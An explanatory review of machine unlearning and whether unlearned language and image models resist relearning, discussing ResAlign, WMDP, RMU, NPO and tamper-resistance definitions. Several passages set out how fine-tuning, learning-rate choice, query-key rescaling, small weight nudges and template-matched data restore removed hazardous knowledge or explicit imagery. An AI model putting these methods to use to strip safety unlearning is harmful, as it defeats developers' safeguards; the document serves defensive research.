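# Can an Unlearned AI Model Be Made Perfectly Resilient to Relearning?

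## Unlearning, fine-tuning and relearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer shows a chosen behaviour or piece of knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Early research responded to the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, which is easy to honour in a database but hard to honour in a neural network. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes how the aims have since widened to removing copyrighted text, toxic output and dangerous capabilities. Relearning happens when further training restores what unlearning removed, intentionally or not.

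In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (usually called ResAlign, after the method it proposes), Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) doubt that a developer can remove something from a trained model so thoroughly that no further training will bring it back. They reason that an attacker can always teach the model the missing ability as if it were a new one. Even if they are right, it matters a good deal whether the teaching takes minutes or months.

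### How training sets a model's weights

A neural network uses numbers called weights, or parameters, to calculate an output from an input. The weights start out random. Pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage of development, adjusts them using a huge and varied collection of data. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading language models now have upwards of a trillion weights, and their developers pretrain them on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

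The adjustment needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A diffusion image model uses a different loss. Its developers add random noise to a captioned picture, the network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. A network that does this well can start from pure noise and a written prompt and produce a new picture by removing the noise in stages.

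Training then consists of gradient steps. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

new θ = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss on a small batch of examples, ∇L is the gradient of that loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a gradient entry of 2, a weight moves by 0.00002. Most practical optimisers rescale the gradient first, but the principle is the same. The model barely changes if the learning rate is too low, and a rate that is too high ruins it. A step count therefore means little without the learning rate, because a model that resists relearning for a thousand steps at one rate may relearn the removed knowledge within fifty at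 another.

Fine-tuning is more of the same process, applied to a model that has already gone through pretraining and usually with a far smaller dataset. A company might fine-tune a general model on its own support conversations, or a hobbyist might fine-tune an image model on twenty photographs of a dog. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. The main cheaper alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a matrix of weights W, LoRA uses

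W′ = W + γ · B · A

in which γ is a fixed scaling factor and A and B are two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns (the "rank" is then 16), the two together hold about 131,000, or less than one per cent as many.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on language models, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA learned just as well on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, whereas LoRA takes only slightly more than running it, so relearning is possible with modest equipment. The best learning rate for LoRA was also about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a developer who tests an unlearned model against both at a single rate has probably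 tested one of them badly.

### What unlearning asks of a model

A database stores each record at a known address, so deleting the record removes it. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes what a language model learns from a sentence as spread over billions of weights and mixed with everything else. The clean solution would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data. Researchers treat the resulting model as the ideal when they judge unlearning, but retraining a large model is usually too expensive. It also requires finding every trace of the unwanted material among trillions of tokens, which Liu considers a lot of work in its own right.

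Unlearning methods try to approximate the never-trained model by fine-tuning the existing one. They use a forget set, which holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which holds data on which performance must not suffer. When the target is a field of knowledge rather than a list of documents, the forget set can only be a sample of that field. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used research papers as their forget set for hazardous biology and general Wikipedia text as their retain set, and hoped the effect would spread from those papers to the whole subject.

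The usual objective joins the two sets in one sum:

minimise F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

F is a loss on the forget set, designed to fall as the unwanted ability disappears. R is a penalty that grows as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets its weight. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as the common formulation for language models, and the ResAlign paper uses the same sum for image models, with a loss on harmful images as the first term. Without R, a model could score very well on F by answering "I don't know" to everything, which would make it useless. If λ is very large, the model hardly changes and keeps the unwanted ability.

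Methods differ mostly in their choice of F. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so that each step makes the unwanted text less probable. This reversed loss has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the updates stay just as strong on examples the model has already forgotten, until the model produces gibberish on every subject.

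Their remedy, NPO, borrows from preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, and keeps only the half that marks an answer as bad. If p is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ the probability before unlearning, the loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. The push on each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as p falls, so the method eases off once an answer has become improbable. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tried both on TOFU, a test in which a model must lose the biographies of some of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of them, and NPO gave reasonable results on half.

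Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) towards a meaningless target whenever the input resembles the forget set. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes a version in which the target is a random direction multiplied by a constant, and the penalty R keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. The WMDP paper first presented the approach under the name CUT. CUT used a less arbitrary direction, calculated by subtracting the activations for a prompt about being an expert from those for a prompt about being a novice.

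This objective rewards a model for not showing an ability, and doesn't account for how further training may change the weights. Its value can be just as low when the ability is only suppressed, and the structure that supports it stays in the weights, as when that structure is removed. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that such methods typically mask capabilities instead of eliminating them.

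### Who does the retraining

Resilience, the degree to which an unlearned model resists relearning, is always relative to a set of attacks and a budget. Three situations are common, and they have quite different requirements.

Relearning is hardest to prevent when an attacker holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced of these models only several months behind the leading closed ones. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a test suite for such attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that the original developer cannot supervise what happens after the download. The attacker picks the data and the learning rate, can try again after each failure, and needs to succeed only once. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights themselves. The method of Prenkaj and colleagues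 instead leaves every original weight in place and adds small gates that damp selected neurons when a prompt touches the unwanted topic. Against adversarial prompts it let through much less than the strongest competing method (a recall of 0.052 against 0.250), but somebody with the files could run the model without the gates.

A customer who fine-tunes through a provider's interface has much less freedom. The customer uploads data, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the weights. The provider can screen the data, mix protective examples into the training, or repair the model afterwards. For this arrangement, Li and colleagues proposed applying unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and before the model goes into service. Screening can fail, however. Hossain and colleagues describe training data that pass a filter and still produce harmful behaviour, and *A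 Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed the safety training from a closed model through its fine-tuning interface. That experiment targeted the model's habit of refusing requests, not unlearned knowledge, but someone could try to restore unlearned knowledge the same way.

An ordinary user may also cause relearning by accident, through benign fine-tuning. The data are harmless, and the user does not want the removed behaviour back and may not know it ever existed. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports that image models can regain suppressed content in this way. Barez and colleagues cite similar findings for language models, where a small amount of unrelated text restored hazardous knowledge. Such accidents can happen with downloaded weights or through an interface. They are, in principle, the easiest of the three cases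 to defend against, because nobody is searching for the settings that do the most damage. A method can therefore withstand accidents but fail against an attacker, so reports of "resilience" are hard to interpret unless they state which was tested.

### How researchers measure what came back

The most common benchmark for unlearning in language models is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li and colleagues designed to test knowledge close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. They report 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. Each question has four possible answers, so scores should be compared with the roughly 25% that a model would get by guessing.

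| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after CUT | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |

A common correction for guessing subtracts the 25 points expected by chance and divides by the remaining 75. On that scale, unlearning reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 54% to about 6%. Its cybersecurity score was only 24% before unlearning, which leaves little room to measure either unlearning or relearning. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%. The loss was much larger in virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the forget set.

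A low WMDP score just after unlearning is weak evidence of resilience to relearning. Li and colleagues also tested their unlearned Yi-34B with an automated search for prompts that would extract the right answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. However, they tried only two questions, and the search changed only the prompt, whereas relearning changes the model's weights. To measure relearning, researchers have to fine-tune the unlearned model and then test it on WMDP again. Even a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into anything harmful.

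For image models, the corresponding measure is the share of outputs that an automatic detector flags as inappropriate. In the ResAlign experiments, Li and colleagues generated pictures from a standard list of risky prompts and counted those in which the detector found sexual content. The lowest possible rate is zero, and the natural ceiling is the original model's rate, not 100%. That rate was 36% for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used open image model.

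An earlier unlearning method, AdvUnlearn, brought this down to 1.8%. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model on harmless pictures for 200 steps, one picture at a time, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The rate rose to about 10% with one dataset and to about 30% with another, which is most of the way back to the original rate.

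## The argument that perfect resilience is impossible

Besides using harmless fine-tuning data, Li and colleagues tested replacing between zero and 100% of it with sexually explicit pictures. Once a fifth of the pictures were explicit, most earlier unlearning methods had lost nearly all their effect. ResAlign held up better, but its output also grew more harmful as the share rose.

Commenting on this result, they call perfect resilience to harmful data "inherently difficult-if not impossible". They reason that an adversary can treat the recovery of unsafe behaviour as a new learning task, and that pretrained diffusion models are good at new tasks because they generalise well and can learn from few examples. They state the claim in one sentence, without proving it or defining "perfect". In an appendix, they repeat it more cautiously for data that are entirely explicit, calling perfect resilience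 "intrinsically difficult" but not "impossible".

For the idea of recovery as a new task, Li and colleagues cite *SOPHON* by Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), which is about people fine-tuning a public model for something its developer never intended, such as guessing a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. The citation fits because the task is new to the model. But *SOPHON* proposes a defence against such fine-tuning, which makes it an odd source for a claim of impossibility. For few-shot ability, they cite the papers that introduced DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, two methods for teaching an image model a new subject or style from a handful of pictures. Those papers show how easily a model learns when nobody has tried to prevent it.

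The argument would apply even to a method that removed every trace of the unwanted ability, so better removal is no answer to it.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The attacker can train the model's weights on examples of the unwanted behaviour.
2. Recovering the behaviour is an ordinary learning task.
3. A useful released model stays good at learning new tasks from few examples.
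4. Nobody can withhold this ability for the unsafe task alone.

Li and colleagues state or clearly assume the first three premises. They never state the fourth, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Imagine an image model that learns any dog, face or style of painting from five pictures but needs a million training steps to learn explicit images. Premises 1 to 3 are true of this model, yet it is extremely resilient. A model that is generally good at learning new tasks can still be bad at learning a few. ResAlign is an attempt to create such an exception, so its developers must believe that premise 4 is at least partly false. The impossibility claim requires premise 4 to hold eventually, against an attacker who tries hard enough.

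### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 fails when people can use the model only through a provider's interface and the provider decides what training to run. For open-weight models, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) mention cryptographic methods that prevent unauthorised changes to the weights in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. These methods only help while the attacker cannot get the key or an unlocked copy, so they replace a machine learning problem with a computer security problem. The premise also assumes that the attacker has suitable training examples. Explicit pictures are easy to find, but datasets on fraud, for instance, are harder to find, according to the same paper.

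Premise 2 is easiest to accept for images. A model can relearn to draw explicit pictures by training on the same denoising loss it first learned from. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* likewise uses one definition of resistance for both learning a new harmful task and undoing a safeguard. The premise is harder to accept for knowledge, because someone who hopes to learn a dangerous procedure from the model doesn't have it and so can't put it in the training data. Fine-tuning on related material might still bring the procedure back if it had stayed in the weights, but that would be reviving suppressed knowledge, which an argument about learning new tasks doesn't cover.

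The obvious reply to premise 3 is that a model can be useful without being easy to fine-tune. Most people who use a language model never train it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered a language model so that ordinary fine-tuning of any kind ruined it. The alteration itself changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks by at most a point. They also prove that an informed attacker can undo the alteration by making the model larger. The premise is stronger for image models, which many people download to personalise. If a protected model also blocked harmless training, its ordinary users would have a reason to break the protection and share the unprotected model.

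The best evidence against premise 4 comes from the paper that Li and colleagues cite for premise 2. Deng and colleagues took a network that sorted photographs into ten simple classes and modified it to resist learning CIFAR-10, a different set of ten classes. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data. The protected network reached an accuracy of 15.2%, compared with 84.8% for an unprotected copy, 62.7% for a fresh network with random weights, and 10% for guessing. The modification had left it 96.2% accurate on its original task.

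So a developer can single out one task, at least for a while. The protection weakened when Deng and colleagues switched to optimisers that adapt their step sizes and trained for 30 further passes. Two of these optimisers brought the protected network to 75.6% and 78.8%. A third averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. The experiment also doesn't directly test premise 4, which is about what a model can still learn, because the 96.2% figure shows only that the network kept what it already knew. Li and colleagues did test whether ResAlign could still learn, and it picked up new subjects and styles about as well as the original model, but the data in that test were harmless.

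### Relearning time

The imaginary model that needs a million steps and the real network that gave way after 50 passes differ in how long they hold out. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this length of time precisely. An attack A specifies which weights to train, the optimiser, the step sizes and the way of drawing examples. Let θ be the released weights, θₜ the weights after t updates, and L the average loss on the attacker's dataset. For a chosen threshold ε, the relearning time is

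τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε

where E is the average over the random choices in the attack. If the loss never gets down to ε, the relearning time is infinite. A real attacker can try several attacks and keep the best, so the quantity that matters is the minimum over a whole family S of them:

τ(θ; S) = the smallest τ(θ; A) for any attack A in S

Adding an attack to the family can shorten the relearning time but never lengthen it. A reported time is therefore an upper limit on the true one, which may be much shorter if the researchers tried few attacks.

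The learning rate can greatly affect how quickly a model relearns. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, that had been unlearned with RMU. They fine-tuned it on the biology part of WMDP and counted the steps until its accuracy passed 60%. At a learning rate of 0.000001, its accuracy was still 56% after 510 steps, but at a rate 30 times higher it passed 60% in about 23 steps. The other nine defences tested also failed at some of the learning rates.

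The definition counts only training updates. Any other work by the attacker, such as first editing the weights in some other way or collecting data for a week, has to be added separately to get the total effort. The definition also doesn't measure whether the model is still useful afterwards. Rosati and colleagues suggest considering only releases and successful attacks that keep the model's loss of general ability within a fixed limit.

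### Three meanings of "perfect"

With relearning time defined, "perfect resilience" can have at least three meanings. In the table, θ stands for the weights of the unlearned model.

| Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|
| No attack succeeds within a budget of T updates | τ(θ; S) > T |
| Relearning is no faster than for a never-trained model | τ(θ; S) ≥ τ(never-trained; S) |
| The weights give no head start over random ones | τ(θ; S) ≥ τ(random; S) |

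In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles into four topics, then made it unlearn the difference between world news and business news. Its accuracy on those two topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to guessing, while its accuracy on sports and science stayed high. They then fine-tuned it on the forgotten topics at three learning rates and kept the fastest result.

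The unlearned model needed 252 steps on average to recover. A copy of BERT-Tiny that had never seen the news data needed only 75, and a network with random weights had not succeeded after 1,000. By these figures the unlearned model meets a budget of 200 steps and relearns more slowly than the never-trained one, but it still has a big head start over random weights. (The never-trained copy is an imperfect comparison, because it had not learned to recognise sports and science articles either.)

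A simple change to the attack overturns two of these verdicts. A language model's attention layers multiply together two sets of weights, called queries and keys. If the attacker multiplies the queries by 32 and divides the keys by 32, the product and every output stay the same, but gradient steps have a different effect. In one run, this cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25, which is well within the budget and faster than the never-trained model's 75 steps. A fair comparison would also rescale the never-trained model, which might then recover faster too.

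Whether a network counts as resilient can also depend on the accuracy threshold. Deng and colleagues compare their protected network with random weights, and count the attacker as partly successful if fine-tuning the protected network beats training from scratch but falls short of fine-tuning the original. With one of the adaptive optimisers, a fresh network reached about 60% accuracy in five passes, while the protected one was still at 56% after 20. An attacker who needed 60% would therefore do better to start from scratch, but one who needed 75% would do better with the protected network, which eventually reached it, whereas the fresh one levelled off near 65%.

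Li and colleagues' argument applies very differently to the three meanings, and is strongest against the demand that a model's weights give an attacker no head start. If general pretraining lets a model learn the unsafe task from a few examples, its weights give the attacker a head start, and by premises 3 and 4, every useful model can learn the task this way.

The argument does not rule out parity with a never-trained model. Both models would face the same new task with the same ability to learn it, so if recovery is entirely new learning, the unlearned model has no advantage. On this argument, unlearning could still achieve parity, the standard by which researchers usually judge it, but that standard offers little protection when a never-trained model also learns fast.

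Under the budget definition, whether perfect resilience is possible depends on the size of the budget, T. The phrase "few-shot learning" suggests that a small budget is enough for the attacker, but neither the sentence nor the papers it cites give a figure for a model whose developer has worked to make the unsafe task hard. An attacker with an unlimited budget wins for a simpler reason.

### Hard cases

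If the family S includes the attack of discarding the released weights and training from scratch, no release can have a longer relearning time than random weights. "No head start" is then the most that any defence can achieve, and an infinite relearning time is impossible if training from scratch can produce the behaviour at all. One version of the impossibility claim is therefore true but uninteresting, since it follows from premises 1 and 2 without relying on few-shot learning.

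Researchers usually exclude this attacker. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes a budget too small to train a language model from scratch, and leaves richer attackers to compute governance, which controls access to hardware. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also exclude attackers who could distil the model by training a new one on its outputs. These exclusions are reasonable for large language models, which are very expensive to pretrain, but less so for a small image classifier like the one in the SOPHON experiments, where training from scratch took a few passes through the data.

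Rosati and colleagues show that a model may not be resilient to relearning even if it gives the same answer to every question, so that no prompt can extract the unwanted ability. Suppose the model's last layer computes Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a list of features that earlier layers extract from the input x. Setting W to zero makes the output equal b for every input. But a small change to W still changes the output by that amount times φ(x), just as it did before W was set to zero. The features needed for the ability are still available, so gradient descent can restore it.

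They tested this on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, by adding a small classifier for news topics and setting one of its matrices to zero. They made 14 versions that all gave the same constant output and differed only in s, a factor that scaled the features entering that matrix. At s = 1, the classifier typically passed 70% accuracy after a single update. At s = 0.02 it took about 306 updates, and at s = 0.015 it did not reach 70% within 500. Small factors did not prevent relearning, however, because dividing the learning rate by s² restores the original speed exactly. The trained matrix stayed unchanged only at s = 0.

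The difference between zero and merely small is clearest in a model with two weights, a and b, which Rosati and colleagues use as an example. The predictor is

f(x) = abx

where x is either −1 or +1, and the task to recover is to output x itself. The squared-error loss is ½(ab − 1)², so the gradient is (ab − 1)·b for the weight a and (ab − 1)·a for the weight b. Consider two releases:

- At (a, b) = (0, 1), the output is 0 for every input. The gradient is −1 for a and 0 for b. One gradient step of size 1 leads to (1, 1), where f(x) = x and the loss is zero.
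- At (a, b) = (0, 0), the output is also 0 for every input. Both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves.

The two models behave identically, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. Both are perfect solutions for a developer who asked only for an output of zero, but one has a relearning time of 1 and the other's is infinite.

The infinite time also depends on which attacks the family includes. The release at (0, 0) is perfectly resilient against a family containing only plain gradient descent from the released weights. But if the attacker first nudges b from 0 to 0.1, the same gradient descent brings the loss from 0.5 to about 0.01 in five steps, so the release is hardly resilient once the family includes a small nudge. Rosati and colleagues raise the same caveat about the Pythia classifier at s = 0, where the lack of a gradient does not protect against someone who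 edits the weights in another way.

### What a defence has to preserve

Relearning time on the unsafe task measures only part of what a developer wants, as the useless constant model shows. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for a successful defence.

A model has strong *resistance* if its harmfulness stays below a threshold however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if crossing the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can run. The defender sets the threshold, for example at the safeguarded model's harmfulness before any attack. A laxer threshold requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues accept this as a research goal but not as a real defence. To measure resistance, they recommend training on a large dataset for many passes, with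 learning rates ranging from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it.

*Stability* means that the protected model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. The protected model should also not become easier to attack with prompts.

*Generalisation* matters because the defender will not have the attacker's data. At a minimum, a defence built on one sample of toxic text should work against an attack using a different sample. A harder test is to build the defence on toxic text and attack with harmful questions and answers. Relearning time is defined for a single attack dataset, so a developer who wants generalisation needs a long relearning time on every dataset the attacker might plausibly assemble.

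*Trainability* means that the protected model learns harmless new tasks in about as many steps as the original. The immunization paper treats this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning, but includes it because fine-tuning has so much commercial and scientific value.

In these terms, Li and colleagues claim that strong resistance and trainability conflict. If the model is no longer trainable, premise 3 fails and the argument from few-shot learning no longer applies, although training from scratch remains possible. To argue that a trainable model can be perfectly resilient, one has to show that premise 4 is false. This would require showing that the same model relearns the unsafe task slowly but learns harmless tasks it has never seen quickly, even when the attacker can choose the learning rate, rescale the weights and perturb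 them to escape flat regions. A low score on the unsafe task after one kind of fine-tuning does not refute premise 4, even if the model scores high on the original task.

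## Reviving a suppressed ability and learning it anew

According to premise 2, an attacker recovers an unlearned behaviour by ordinary learning. Experiments in which the behaviour returns after a few dozen steps do not establish this. A model could recover that quickly because it is a good few-shot learner, or because it never lost the behaviour.

### Suppression and removal

When unlearning only suppresses an ability, the structure that supports it stays in the weights, so restoring it takes little fine-tuning, which may only need to reverse a small change in the last few layers. If that structure has been removed, fine-tuning has to build the ability from the examples, as it would in a never-trained model.

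Li and colleagues' argument is about removal. If a suppressed ability comes back in fifty steps, this is evidence that the unlearning was shallow, but not evidence about how fast the model learns new things. A developer may still hope for a better method.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly for single facts. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Suppose a developer trains one model on documents with the true year, 1948, and another on documents that all give 1949, then makes both models unlearn the date. Removal is complete if nobody could tell from the weights which model had seen which year. In symbols,

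I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights (which depend on Y), U is the unlearning procedure, and I is the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity gives no clue to the other.

Measuring this directly would require training a large model many times, so researchers use two indirect tests. The first leaves the answers out of the relearning data, so any answer that returns must have come from the weights. The second runs the same attack on a model that was never trained on the material, to see how long it takes to learn it. By the first test, the image models that resumed producing sexual content after fine-tuning on harmless pictures had kept much of that ability.

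### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's experiment uses facts that nobody can infer from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. They made a model unlearn 785 such facts, fine-tuned it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157 with four-option questions. The fine-tuning could make the model willing to answer such questions again, but it couldn't teach the model the answers to the 157 it was tested on.

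The researchers used Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and four datasets. Three covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subject areas with little in common, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates. The fourth, Random Birthdays, paired invented names with random birth years, and the researchers first taught it to the model by fine-tuning. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and fine-tuning on every wrong answer to each question. They limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

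Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original model's accuracy, both after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, far above the rate from guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right, so guessing gives a rate of 25% or more. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the historical dates, they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained questions had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

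For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rate for the other two methods stayed below 35%, so the model's accuracy was also below 35%. A copy of Llama that had never been trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, with a margin of error of about five points. Those two methods may therefore have removed the birthdays completely.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. Its set of birthdays contained some names twice with different dates, and retraining did recover what the model had unlearned. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the recovery disappeared for the two methods. They suspect, though only from a single dataset, that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, tests such as TOFU, in which a model first learns about invented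 authors by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more effective than it is.

To check that retraining can recover hidden facts, Deeb and Roger hid some on purpose. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until its accuracy reached 98%, and then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but the facts must still have been in the model, because unlearning had not changed the layers that held them. Retraining on other birthdays raised accuracy to 83%.

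A low recovery rate on this test doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some would not necessarily uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

### Data too thin to teach the answer

An attacker who wants hazardous knowledge may not have hundreds of related facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried much weaker material. For WMDP, they picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a language model use the articles to write paragraphs of general background. They made sure no paragraph directly answered a test question. They then asked the model being tested 70 questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10.

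Zephyr-7B's average score was 5.92 before unlearning. Gradient ascent, applied through LoRA, lowered it to 1.67, and fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised it to 5.2. After unlearning with NPO, fine-tuning raised the score from 1 to 5.08. These scores measure the general quality of a reply, and the unlearned models tended to produce garbled text, so part of the gain may come from the models writing coherent sentences again. Against RMU, the attack restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

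When a model recovers a specific name that was missing from its retraining data, that is harder to explain as new learning. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on material about Harry Potter, made it unlearn the same material, and then retrained it on excerpts without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked who campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the retrained model again answered "Hermione Granger". Retraining recovered the missing name in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, but it worked less often after longer unlearning.

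A toy experiment gives one explanation. The researchers made Llama-2-7B memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" occurred between one and seven times. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, and then fine-tuned it on text that always stopped at "Anthony" and never contained "Mark". The table gives the share of test prompts after which the model produced the pair again.

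| Fine-tuning steps | Pair occurred once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names improbable but had left the link between them, so making "Anthony" likely again also made "Mark" likely. The link was strong only if the model had often seen the two names together. Such links cannot fully explain relearning, though, because the facts that Deeb and Roger recovered were unrelated to the facts they retrained on. The questions about both sets of facts did have the same form.

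### The form of the sentence

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of form and topic. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that relearning data work better the closer they are in topic to the forgotten material. But BLUR's datasets differed in size, and its developers measured recovery after one pass through each, so the closest data could also get the most training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and used each one's best result during training, most of the advantage of closer data disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

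They then made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU and tested whether it could still give their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for full names, in the same words as the test, but only those of other authors. To measure closeness of form, the researchers used

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

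where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other. The second set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the first had 0.23.

The second set, made up of questions about strangers, restored far more names with each of the three unlearning methods tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, it restored the names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though those questions contain the names. Since the second set never mentions the ten authors, the model cannot have learned their names from it.

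Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and a keyword (the name itself). During unlearning, the loss rose much more on the template than on the keyword, so in effect the model had mostly unlearned how to begin the sentence. Training on the same kind of sentence restored the beginning, and the model then produced the name.

This suggests a simple remedy: paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that no single template can absorb the change. With paraphrases, the loss rose about equally on template and keyword, and after 50 unlearning steps the second relearning set no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers about retained authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing. But the relearning questions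 still had the original form, and an attacker could paraphrase them too. The names also came from fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's warning about facts taught this way applies here.

### Comparison with a retrained model

Many other relearning experiments train on the forget set itself, which gives the model the answers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this with Yi-6B, an open language model. Its accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% before unlearning, between 66% and 71% after one common form of unlearning (depending on the learning rate), and about 77% after one further pass through the forget set. This recovery alone could be either revival or fast new learning, so the researchers also compared the model's internal activations before and after unlearning. They found them largely intact, which points to suppression.

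Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if a brief round of fine-tuning restores nearly all the lost accuracy, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on retained material. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. The researchers found this exceptionally hard to achieve across several methods and models, with only one apparent case. Repeated unlearning requests could produce irreversible forgetting, but usually by wrecking the model. Their definition allows the attacker only as much data as the forget set contains, so forgetting they class as irreversible might still be reversed with more data.

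Small image classifiers take little compute to retrain from scratch without the forget set, so unlearned networks can be compared directly with retrained ones. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class image set from the SOPHON experiments. Their forget set held 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Typical pictures would not have worked, because a network recognises a typical airplane whether or not it has seen that photograph before. A network retrained without the unusual pictures scored just under 50% on them.

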